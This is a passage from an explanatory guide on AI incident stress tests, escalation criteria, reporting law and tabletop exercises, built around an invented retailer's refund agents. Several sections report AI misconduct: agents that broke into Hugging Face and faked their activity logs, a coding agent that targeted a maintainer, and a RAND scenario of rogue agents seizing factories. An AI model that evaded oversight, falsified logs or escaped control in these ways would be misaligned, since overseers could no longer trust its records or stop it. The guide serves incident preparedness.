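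The association suggests writing one scenario that the firm considers severe but plausible, then adding "stress factors" during the test until the service fails. The firm can then show compliance on the first part and still learn where its limit is. The PRA also wants firms to test some scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance. The retailer could start with the severe case and remove the standby agent halfway through the test.

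### Why people underrate compound cases

Two unlikely failures at once sound like something a board can ignore. Suppose the invented retailer thinks that the corrupted feed has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, and that the long outage of the standby agent also has a 5% chance. If the two are independent, meaning that one makes the other no more or less likely, the chance of both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

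Now suppose that the record feed and the standby agent both run on the same cloud provider. Trouble at the provider could cause both failures, so a corrupted feed makes an outage of the standby agent more likely. If its chance rises to 20% in a year when the feed has failed, the chance of both becomes

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 in 100.

The compound case is now four times as likely, although neither failure has become more common. The standby agent fails in 20% of the years with a corrupted feed and about 4.2% of the others, which still averages to 5% of all years. A manager who checked each system's record separately would see a 5% failure rate for each, whether or not the failures were linked. Even if the two always failed together, the separate records would look the same, but the chance of both failing in a given year would be 5%.

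The comparison understates the difference, because a shared cause tends to make failures happen together, while two unrelated failures in the same year usually happen months apart. If each lasts about two weeks, the unrelated failures overlap less than one time in ten, which puts the chance of an overlap at roughly 1 in 5,000.

All of these probabilities are invented, and a real retailer would have trouble estimating the 20%. But it could still see the problem by finding out what its two agents have in common. They share the records, the refund policy and perhaps the model. A fault in any of these could be a common cause, which is a single fault that disables several systems or controls at once.

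Danmarks Nationalbank notes that the dependencies behind securities trading are often invisible because they function so well, and that most firms' contingency plans assume the rest of the sector is operating normally. The Danish scenario deliberately broke that kind of assumption. The manipulation went on for weeks, so the same attack could have damaged both the data and the backups needed to restore them.

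Risk registers make this worse because each entry often has its own owner, so it may be nobody's job to check whether the fallback in one entry depends on the system in another.

### Reverse stress testing

A reverse stress test starts with the damage, unlike the levels so far, which all start with a fault. An older UK rule, the PRA's *SYSC 20.2 Reverse stress testing requirements*, required firms to test their business plan "to failure". They had to identify circumstances that would make the plan unviable, assess how likely those were, and act if the risk was unacceptably high.

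The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a large exercise of this kind in 2026. It covered geopolitical risk, not AI, but it shows what happens when many organisations have to start from an outcome and work back to a scenario that could cause it.

In her December 2025 speech *Evidence-based supervision*, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, explained that regular European stress tests give every bank the same adverse scenario (Buch, 2025). This makes the results comparable, but the scenario is harsher for some banks than for others and may not be the one a particular bank should worry about most. Buch also described a "risk assessment paradox", in which many analytical tools become less useful just when new risks are emerging, because they rely on past data.

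The ECB therefore set a minimum fall in the core capital ratio, 300 basis points (three percentage points), and required each of 110 banks to design a geopolitical scenario that would cause it. This ratio compares a bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, with its assets weighted by risk. Buch put the ratio at around 16% for euro area banks, so the minimum fall would reduce it to about 13%.

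The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* explains the target for capital loss. In EU banking sectors that had lost capital in a given year over the previous 15 to 20 years, the median loss was around 225 to 250 basis points. The target was somewhat higher, and around a fifth of the banks chose an even higher one. The banks couldn't assume any new government support.

The ECB (2026) announced the results on 31 July. The banks' scenarios varied widely, and common triggers included military conflict, supply chain disruption, sanctions and cyber attacks. Most banks translated their scenarios into losses sensibly, usually through bad loans or lower interest income. When asked separately about operational problems, 86 banks named cyber attacks and 44 named disruption at outside suppliers, although these risks did not count towards the 300 points.

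The weaknesses are more instructive. Some banks projected losses that did not fit their own scenarios, or that had no clear connection to the parts of the business most exposed to the events described. Several projected a large loss of capital but barely any loss of liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank needs to meet its payments, although the two losses have usually occurred together in past crises. Some banks also expected to keep expanding through the crisis.

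Other banks needed enormous shocks to reach the target. This result alone doesn't show whether the banks were unusually safe or their models' results hardly changed when conditions worsened. The ECB said the second explanation would be a cause for concern.

Each bank's planned response looked reasonable on its own, but the plans overlapped in a way that no single bank could have seen. Across the banks, 59% intended to cut or suspend dividends and other payouts, 50% to reduce or stop new business, and 40% to sell portfolios of assets. If many banks sell at once, there may be few buyers and poor prices, so the responses could fail together, much like two systems that share a cause of failure.

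Critics included Pielichata (2026), who reported in *Crisis?* that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. Only about a quarter explicitly mentioned a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The ECB replies that it asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, not the most likely one. That is fair, but a bank that can reach the target with a familiar risk has little reason to look for an unfamiliar one. Asking for two or three quite different scenarios would reduce this problem.

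Grünbichler (2026) objected in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price* that only a market could price insurance against such losses, and that no such market exists. This is a good reason not to treat the 300 points as a measure of the size of the risk. The objection matters less if the purpose is to find out how a bank could get into trouble and whether its plans make sense.

### Working backwards from the refund agent

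The invented retailer can run a small version of the same test. It starts with one of its limits, 10,000 wrong approvals from a single failure, and asks how the agent could get there:

| Share of all requests wrongly approved | Time to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day |
| 30% | Just over 3 days |
| 5% | 20 days |
| 1% | 100 days |

The first row is frightening but probably not the most dangerous, since someone would surely notice if the agent approved everything. The third row has the same 5% error rate as the adverse case, but nobody stops the agent after three days. It seems quite plausible that the fault would last 20 days, since the retailer's staff still draw their sample from complaints. None of the four levels includes this case. The retailer had assumed that its controls would catch the smaller fault, and the reverse test gives it a reason to check that assumption.

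The error rate in the 1% row is only twice the baseline, so it could pass for ordinary variation for months. By then the retailer might have accepted it as the new baseline.

The other limit, a seven-day wait for a decision, leads to different scenarios. The retailer would exceed it only if both agents were out of action and the staff couldn't keep up. The retailer then looks for a single event that could cause all of this, such as a failure at a shared cloud provider or corrupted records that nobody can repair quickly. It could also consider a case where the decision comes on time but the money doesn't. Both agents depend on one payment system, and if that stopped for a week, customers would go unpaid even though every AI system was working. The limit on decisions doesn't cover this delay, so the retailer should probably count the days until the customer has the money.

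The ECB's finding about shared responses also applies here. The second supplier presumably offers its standby agent to other retailers. If the same cloud failure disables all their main agents, they will all request the standby on the same morning. The retailer should check before that happens whether its contract guarantees enough capacity for 10,000 requests a day.

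## Tracing detection and escalation

The invented retailer's reverse stress test showed that a 5% error rate could last for 20 days, because staff only check decisions that customers complain about. To check whether a fault would last that long, the writer asks at each point on the scenario's timeline what signal of the fault exists, who sees it, when it counts as an alarm, and whom that person must tell.

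### From a signal to an alarm

Signals often appear well before anyone treats them as an alarm. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported for the San Francisco news site Mission Local that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, about two months before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

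How OpenAI responded to its early signals is unclear. At the company's request, the outside investigators agreed not to examine how well it had investigated the problem or whether its safeguards had worked. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, so anyone relying on those logs would have been misled. Scenario writers should therefore ask whether the failing system can alter the signal meant to reveal the failure.

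AI developers usually monitor in layers. Filters screen conversations as they happen, slower programs recheck whatever the filters flag, and developers periodically review the logs for problems that both missed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure may not apply to other kinds of AI system, but it is a reason to begin at least one version of a scenario with a phone call from a customer. The person who answers may not know that the call matters or whom to pass it to.

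### What an audit of 100 decisions can catch

Suppose the invented retailer's staff now audit 100 randomly chosen decisions a day instead of sampling from complaints. They raise an alarm if they find four or more errors.

The number of errors in the sample depends partly on luck. If the agent gets a share p of its decisions wrong, the chance of finding exactly k errors among 100 is

P(k) = C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

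where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k decisions out of 100. The chance of an alarm on a given day is 1 minus the chances of finding zero, one, two or three errors.

At the baseline error rate of 0.5%, the audit raises an alarm on about 0.2% of days, or one false alarm about every 20 months. In the adverse case, with 5% of decisions wrong, it raises an alarm on about 74% of days. The mean wait is then 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.4 days, and the chance of no alarm in all three days of the adverse case is below 2%. If the retailer runs the audit every day, the 20-day version from the reverse stress test is no longer believable.

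In the adverse case, the agent makes 500 wrong approvals a day, so on average about 700 of the total 1,500 go through before the alarm. More than half of the damage comes after it, while the retailer is working out what to do, and a better audit can't shorten that delay.

The severe case is six times as bad, with 30% of decisions wrong. If the auditors could recognise the errors, they would find about 30 on the first day. But they check against the same corrupted feed as the agent, so they see nothing unusual until a fortnightly reconciliation, when finance staff compare the records with the stock in the warehouse. Detection takes 14 days, ten times as long as for the much smaller fault. (This assumes that the corruption starts just after a reconciliation. If it could start on any day, the average wait would be about a week.)

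Staff could detect the errors by checking a few decisions against the returned goods instead of the records. If they checked 10 of the 100 sampled decisions this way and raised an alarm at two or more errors, they would raise it on about 85% of days in the severe case and about 0.1% of days at baseline. A bigger sample wouldn't help without such checks, since even auditing all 10,000 decisions against bad records would find nothing.

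### Who has to know

An escalation trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, for referring an incident to a higher level of authority. "Tell the director about serious errors" is a poor trigger because somebody has to decide which errors are serious, and officials disagree even about when a crisis begins.

For the invented retailer, the escalation plan could require the lead auditor to phone the operations manager the same day if the audit finds four errors, and authorize the manager to switch to the standby agent. If the audit still finds four errors the day after the switch, the fault is probably not in the main agent, and the manager has to call the executive responsible for refunds. A mismatch at the reconciliation should go straight to the executive, since the standby agent reads the same records. Each trigger also needs a named deputy in case the first person doesn't answer.

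Sometimes the person at the next level hears the warning and does nothing. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025, recommends that companies give staff a protected way to raise concerns outside the normal management chain. OpenAI's testers might have used such a channel when they felt that something was slightly off before the sycophantic update went out.

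### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Very few people have checked whether written escalation criteria would pick up real AI incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried it with criteria of their own. They collected 27 candidate dimensions from AI regulation and from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria in a flowchart:

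1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exemption, such as one for military use, exclude it?
3. Is it one of a few events that call for immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt? These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and loss of control by the developer.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that all of them should be assessed together?
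5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and is that harm at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means that it needs international coordination, "alert" means that governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that it needs no international response, though it can still be terrible for the people involved.

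For each of ten incidents, the researchers asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence at different points in time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change. These were the results:

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
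| Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, make sexualised deepfakes without consent | Escalate |
| An AI agent platform leaves its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
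| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had an obvious role. The espionage campaign, for example, triggered immediate escalation. The exposed database had so far caused little harm, but it prompted an alert as a near miss. The criteria excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

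The deepfakes and the psychological harm were harder to escalate. At the peak, Grok's users were producing about 6,700 images an hour, but no single image would have counted as severe. Both cases escalated only because the fourth criterion let the researchers assess many small harms together.

Even then, the study isn't quite consistent about these two cases. It reports that they passed the severity test once grouped, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way of combining those scores. On a strict reading of the written criteria, then, two of the five escalations shouldn't have happened. The researchers evidently thought both incidents deserved escalation, and I would guess most regulators would agree.

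Before the school shooting, OpenAI's internal systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, but escalation allegedly failed. The criteria still exclude the incident at the first step because AI didn't cause the shooting. This is the most uncomfortable result, though it is defensible for a framework about harm caused by AI. A company writing its own triggers should also cover dangers that its system detects but does not cause.

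### Why the criteria miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues explain the difficult cases with three layers. The bottom layer is data, meaning who can observe what. The middle layer is definitions, such as what counts as an incident and how to score the harm, and the top layer is triggers. A gap in one layer affects those above it. The invented retailer's severe case fails at the data layer. Four errors is a sensible threshold and everyone knows what a wrong approval is, but the auditors have bad data.

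The researchers used the ten cases and a reading of current laws to identify four design patterns that lead to missed incidents. One is waiting for confirmed harm. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but never learn what the thief did with them. The researchers argue for escalating before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the risk and its result. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

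Another pattern is judging each incident separately, which would have missed the deepfakes. The researchers also criticise legal thresholds that nobody can test in practice. A developer can't easily tell from its logs whether it has infringed an obligation under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". Very precise thresholds can also be too high, and a cyber breach that harms 10,000 people could fall below all of them.

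The fourth pattern is treating every harm as an event with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This problem has no start or end date, so a trigger that responds to the presence of harm would either stay on permanently or never activate.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The same researchers built the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, so there is no independent check on the study's judgement that an incident was "correctly" caught. They acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every AI risk and that other assessors might have judged them differently, and they recommend exercises with outside participants. Their criticisms of the laws rest mainly on reading the texts, as of April 2026.

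Another problem is that nearly all ten incidents were already notorious. A test on such cases can show that the criteria miss serious incidents, but not how often they would escalate trivial ones. Similarly, if the retailer tested its refund audit only on days when the agent had failed, it would miss any false alarms the audit raises on other days.

### Monitoring harms that never start or stop

For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm triggers escalation. Financial firms already do this with fraud. They expect some losses, track them against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Impact tolerances are a related idea.

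The proposal has three steps. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's "risk factors" and the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measures overlap but differ. They would then monitor continuously, whereas current disclosures are snapshots. Finally, they would set thresholds, such as a spike above the baseline or an increase that lasts for a defined period. According to the study, reliable baselines will require a lot of data, most of which only the developers hold, and developers will otherwise each set their own.

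The invented retailer needs something similar for the slowest fault in its reverse stress test, an error rate that doubles from 0.5% to 1%. The daily audit would raise an alarm on only about 1.8% of days, so the first alarm would take nearly eight weeks on average. The retailer would have roughly a 16% chance of passing its limit of 10,000 wrong approvals with no alarm at all. A running total works much better because, over 30 days, the audits would find about 15 errors at the baseline rate and about 30 at the doubled rate, and a total of 30 would almost never occur by chance at the baseline rate.

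The main weakness of tolerance-based monitoring is that the baseline may already be unacceptable. If an alarm sounds only when the number of people affected each week rises from 500,000 to 700,000, the 500,000 becomes the accepted norm. A fixed ceiling based on how much harm is tolerable would address this. The proposal allows thresholds for specific categories of harm, but someone would have to choose them, and a developer choosing its own has a strong incentive to set them above current levels.

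### What the law requires companies to report

A scenario also has to establish when an organisation must tell the authorities. Legislators have set different triggers in the EU's AI Act; California's SB 53, which covers developers of frontier models; and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms. The table draws on Sidhu and colleagues for the two AI laws and on Gomez and colleagues for DORA.

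| Law | What triggers a report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | In force since January 2026 |
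| DORA | Thresholds including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, over 24 hours' duration, two or more EU countries affected, and more than €100,000 in financial impact | In force since January 2025 |

Under the AI Act, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for other reportable incidents. This duty covers high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty probably won't matter in practice until then. The separate rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the Code of Practice includes incident reporting.

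SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident.

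DORA's thresholds are much lower and easier to measure. DORA also requires firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause, which neither AI law does. If the invented retailer were a bank, its severe case would pass the 24-hour threshold on the second day, but nobody would know for twelve more days.

The Hugging Face break-in was the first prominent test of SB 53. A deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for the law to cover it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had examined the law's four categories of incident in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three require actual harm of a kind that hadn't happened. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased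 catastrophic risk. They thought the first two of these conditions were arguably met but the third would be hard to satisfy, since the damage was limited and nobody was injured.

The public learned about the incident because both companies chose to disclose it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. On 18 November, the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations, which are not yet law, to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown.

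Scenario writers won't learn much from SB 53 reports for now. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and the state will publish its first summary in 2027 at the earliest, according to CalMatters (2025).

### Early triggers and the cost of false alarms

The best argument for early triggers is that people usually can't tell how serious an incident is until they have investigated it. Arnold and Llerena point out that SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report until it has established deception and increased risk, although reports are meant to help others establish such things. Developers also see most warning signs first but, as Gomez and colleagues note, have the least incentive to report them.

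Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a very early trigger. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a safety case arguing that it doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The proposal is appealing because the developer defines the triggers in advance and near misses count. However, a thorough safety case contains many claims, and small pieces of evidence against some of them will turn up all the time.

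California's emergency office defends a narrow trigger. It told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. In slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised governments to avoid deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and not to assume that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. This is hardly neutral advice, since the companies the Forum represents would have to write the reports, but a team filling in forms during the first hours of an incident does have less time to contain it.

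False alarms also wear people down. Sidhu and colleagues describe the burden that large volumes of alerts place on the staff who have to check them. The invented retailer can work out this trade-off by changing the number of errors that sets off its alarm:

| Errors needed | False alarms at baseline | Alarm in the adverse case | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Every 11 days | 96% of days | 1.0 days |
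| 3 | Every 10 weeks | 88% of days | 1.1 days |
| 4 | Every 20 months | 74% of days | 1.4 days |
| 5 | Every 17 years | 56% of days | 1.8 days |

Lowering the threshold from four errors to two would detect the adverse case about a third of a day sooner and prevent roughly 150 wrong approvals, but staff would also have about 33 false alarms a year to handle. After the first dozen, they might well stop taking the alarms seriously, and the actual wait would then be longer than the table shows.

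Whether this is a good trade depends on what the alarm triggers. If two errors froze all refunds, 10,000 customers would have to wait every 11 days for no reason, but auditing another 100 decisions that afternoon would add little work. The retailer can use both thresholds, running the extra audit after two errors and calling the operations manager after four.

Reporting laws could work the same way. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first, with details after the incident is over, when a full report would interfere with containment. The Future Society also recommends duties that increase with severity, but would keep near-miss reporting voluntary. That would limit the number of reports, but it would also have let OpenAI largely decide whether to report the Hugging Face break-in, unless legislators counted a break-in at another company as severe in itself.

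## Testing decisions in tabletop exercises

When an alarm goes off, somebody has to respond. If the invented retailer's fortnightly reconciliation shows that the records don't match the stock in the warehouse, the executive responsible for refunds has to decide what to do about the agent. A tabletop exercise lets the retailer find out, before it loses any money, whether the executive would decide in time and what they would want to know first. Writing down whose decision it is doesn't show either of these things.

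### How an exercise runs

Most participants are players, who make the decisions. A facilitator runs the discussion, a briefer presents the situation and answers questions about it, and a notetaker records what the players decide. Players can take their own jobs or somebody else's, but taking their own is better for testing a plan because the gaps in their real knowledge then affect their decisions.

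In an exercise on the invented retailer's compound case, the players would be the refunds executive, the operations manager, and the heads of finance and customer service. Someone from outside the group should play the second supplier, because players who imagine the supplier's answers themselves will tend to imagine helpful ones.

The briefing contains only what the players would know at that moment. In this scenario, it is the fourteenth day of the fault, finance staff have just found the mismatch, and nobody knows how many refunds have gone wrong. The 30% error rate appears only in the facilitator's notes.

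The exercise then proceeds in turns. In each turn the players learn something, discuss it and decide what to do, and then the facilitator moves the clock forward. The facilitator also hands out new information, called injects. For example, the second supplier might phone to say that the standby agent will be unavailable for 15 days. A good inject gives the players a new choice or takes one away. An angry post from a customer adds pressure but tests little unless somebody has to answer it.

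How well an exercise tests decisions depends largely on how hard the facilitator pushes for specifics. *Test your scenario* (2026), a set of exercises from the Australian government's National AI Centre, advises that if a player says "we would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded.

The notetaker should record when each decision happened in scenario time and what the players knew. Without the times, a decision to stop the agent looks the same whether the players reach it on the first day or the fifth. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal for real incidents at AI developers, recommends practices that suit an exercise equally well: recording who made the final decision, on what basis and when; keeping what investigators observed separate from how they interpreted it; and preserving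 their disagreements.

In the debrief, the players review their decisions and agree on what to change, who will change it and by when. Facilitators usually set a no-blame rule, because people who expect criticism won't admit that they didn't know whom to call.

### What players can't find out by talking

Tabletop exercises are good at showing whether players know who has the authority to act. If two players each think they are authorized to stop an AI agent, or neither does, the group finds out within minutes. Exercises also show what information is missing, because someone asks for a figure that nobody has.

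Tabletop exercises can also test communication. In *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cyber security, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky report that exercises revealed people inside and outside their organisation who were missing from their documented workflow. They suggest checking whether the lists of people to call in are up to date.

Timing is harder to test because the facilitator controls the clock. A player may say that restoring the data will take two hours, but the exercise can't test that estimate because nobody restores the data. The facilitator should use durations measured elsewhere.

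For the same reason, an exercise can't show whether a technical fix works. At PocketOS, an exercise could have revealed that nobody knew whom to phone at Railway, but only restoring from the backups could have shown whether they were usable. The invented retailer plans to run its standby agent on a checked copy of the records, and it can test that plan by making a copy and running the agent on it. West and Gologorsky similarly recommend hands-on technical labs, repeated at comparable difficulty, to measure whether analysts are getting faster and more accurate.

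Players also know that nothing is at stake in an exercise. If they hesitate anyway, that is a bad sign, because people will probably hesitate longer when real money is at risk. This does not show whether exercises improve later performance.

### Three governments and a model they had paid for

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, developed the exercises. Each country had one session, in which 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members over two turns.

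In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyber attacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with equivalent abilities and few safeguards. Its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it. The government had leverage over FlowGPT's developer, but no company could recall copies of the second model, so a plan that relied on pressing the developer would have stopped working halfway through.

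The officials disagreed about when the attacks became a national crisis rather than just a bad period for the cyber agencies. They also struggled over acting against the developer, because doing so meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a company the state regarded as a strategic asset. Ordinary organisations have this problem on a smaller scale. If the invented retailer's refunds executive had championed the agent, it would be wise to give someone else the authority to stop it as well.

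Proposals on infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. The officials also discussed whether to keep threat intelligence within a small group of trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. They considered how to use the attention a crisis brings to fund lasting preparation.

The priorities that emerged correspond closely to what had held the officials up:

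| What held the officials up | What they wanted in place beforehand |
|---|---|
| They debated what they were facing instead of responding | Escalation thresholds agreed in advance |
| Agencies had no baseline for how exposed important systems were | Systematic reviews of cyber defences |
| They depended on the developer's own account of the risks | Independent technical capacity to evaluate models |
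| The developer chose what to share | Regular information flows, with public funding and procurement as leverage |
| Broad warnings and silence both helped little | Specific, practical advice for the people most exposed |
| International negotiations were too slow | Agreements between countries that can take effect quickly |

Officials in three countries ran into the same problems, which is some evidence that the problems are real. But all three groups played the same scenario, which made some of these conclusions almost inevitable. Someone playing a minister whose only source of information is the developer is very likely to ask for another source. The exercises also didn't test the remedies. To test them, the organisers could recruit new groups, give half of them an agreed threshold, and compare how long each half takes to act.

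### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's American researchers run a longer series of exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far. The premise is that the US government probably won't manage AGI mainly through rules made in advance, and that policy will instead develop through crises, so it makes sense to prepare for some.

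*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) shows the design most clearly. It covers four exercises from 2025. Each lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation from them, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Players act as senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the US president on security, and must recommend a course of action to the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

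The first turn opens with a huge cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. The facilitator then asks the players to reassess their first-turn recommendations. Some groups also consider what could have prevented the crisis.

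In every run, the players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war. They would want China in a coalition against terrorists, and would need its rapid cooperation to stop a rogue AI agent from spreading. A government that mobilised against China in the first week would find it hard to ask for its help a week later.

Players therefore looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening critical infrastructure's defences. This is probably the most transferable idea in the series. The invented retailer's managers, who don't know whether the fault lies in the model, the records or the policy, can also look for a response that would be right in all three cases.

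All four groups wanted to shut down particular machines and systems but not everything, and doubted that the government could do this. It would need to know which systems existed and to work at short notice with the companies that built or ran them, some of which were abroad. In one run, players pointed out that the rogue agent would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks on which their plans relied. Two groups wanted plans for addressing the public but couldn't agree on what to ask people to do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

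About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, not current or former officials, and most players in the third exercise were junior analysts. The researchers also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. So the results are better evidence of what informed people would worry about than of what a real National Security Council would do.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a tabletop exercise in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company asks for government support, saying it has reached AGI. The players' advice depended on whether they believed the technical claims and how much time they thought was left. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted faster and more aggressive action.

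*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic. Participants wanted better biological surveillance and early warning more than any other capability.

In all three scenarios, players wanted to know more before they acted. This is partly due to the method, since RAND's notetakers listen for capabilities and plans that players wish they had, and players don't have to give anything up to wish for one. As a next step, Smith and colleagues have proposed giving future players some of these capabilities, such as rapid attribution, to see how much they help.

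Peter Huang took part in a similar simulation in Washington in April 2025, about a possible loss of control at an AI company. "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual," he said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every such crisis. That seems right, but a plan can still specify who makes decisions and what they may do before they understand the cause.

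### From the first CISA exercises to federal guidance

In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. It lasted four hours and brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft site in Virginia. The players, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and other organisations, responded to a simulated cyber attack involving an AI system. The exercise focused mainly on how they would share information and work together, and was intended to help CISA write a playbook for such incidents.

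A second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that used AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. This order is sensible because the first exercise gathers material for a plan and the second checks whether people can follow it. CISA also released the scenarios for others to use.

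More recent federal guidance covers agents that act without instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. One is to prepare staff and the organisation to respond to incidents, alongside the technical controls. In December, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* on further guidance from the agency about defending against attacks that use AI.

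CISA's role in a federal response has become less certain. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported in November that the new task force did not include CISA, and that experts thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. A government exercise that gives CISA its 2024 role might therefore rehearse an outdated arrangement.

AI companies hold exercises of their own. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have been privately working through how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophic AI event. The work focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. As Curi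 describes them, these sessions deal more with the politics after an incident than with containing it, though the companies may well rehearse containment separately.

### Exercises that fit into an hour

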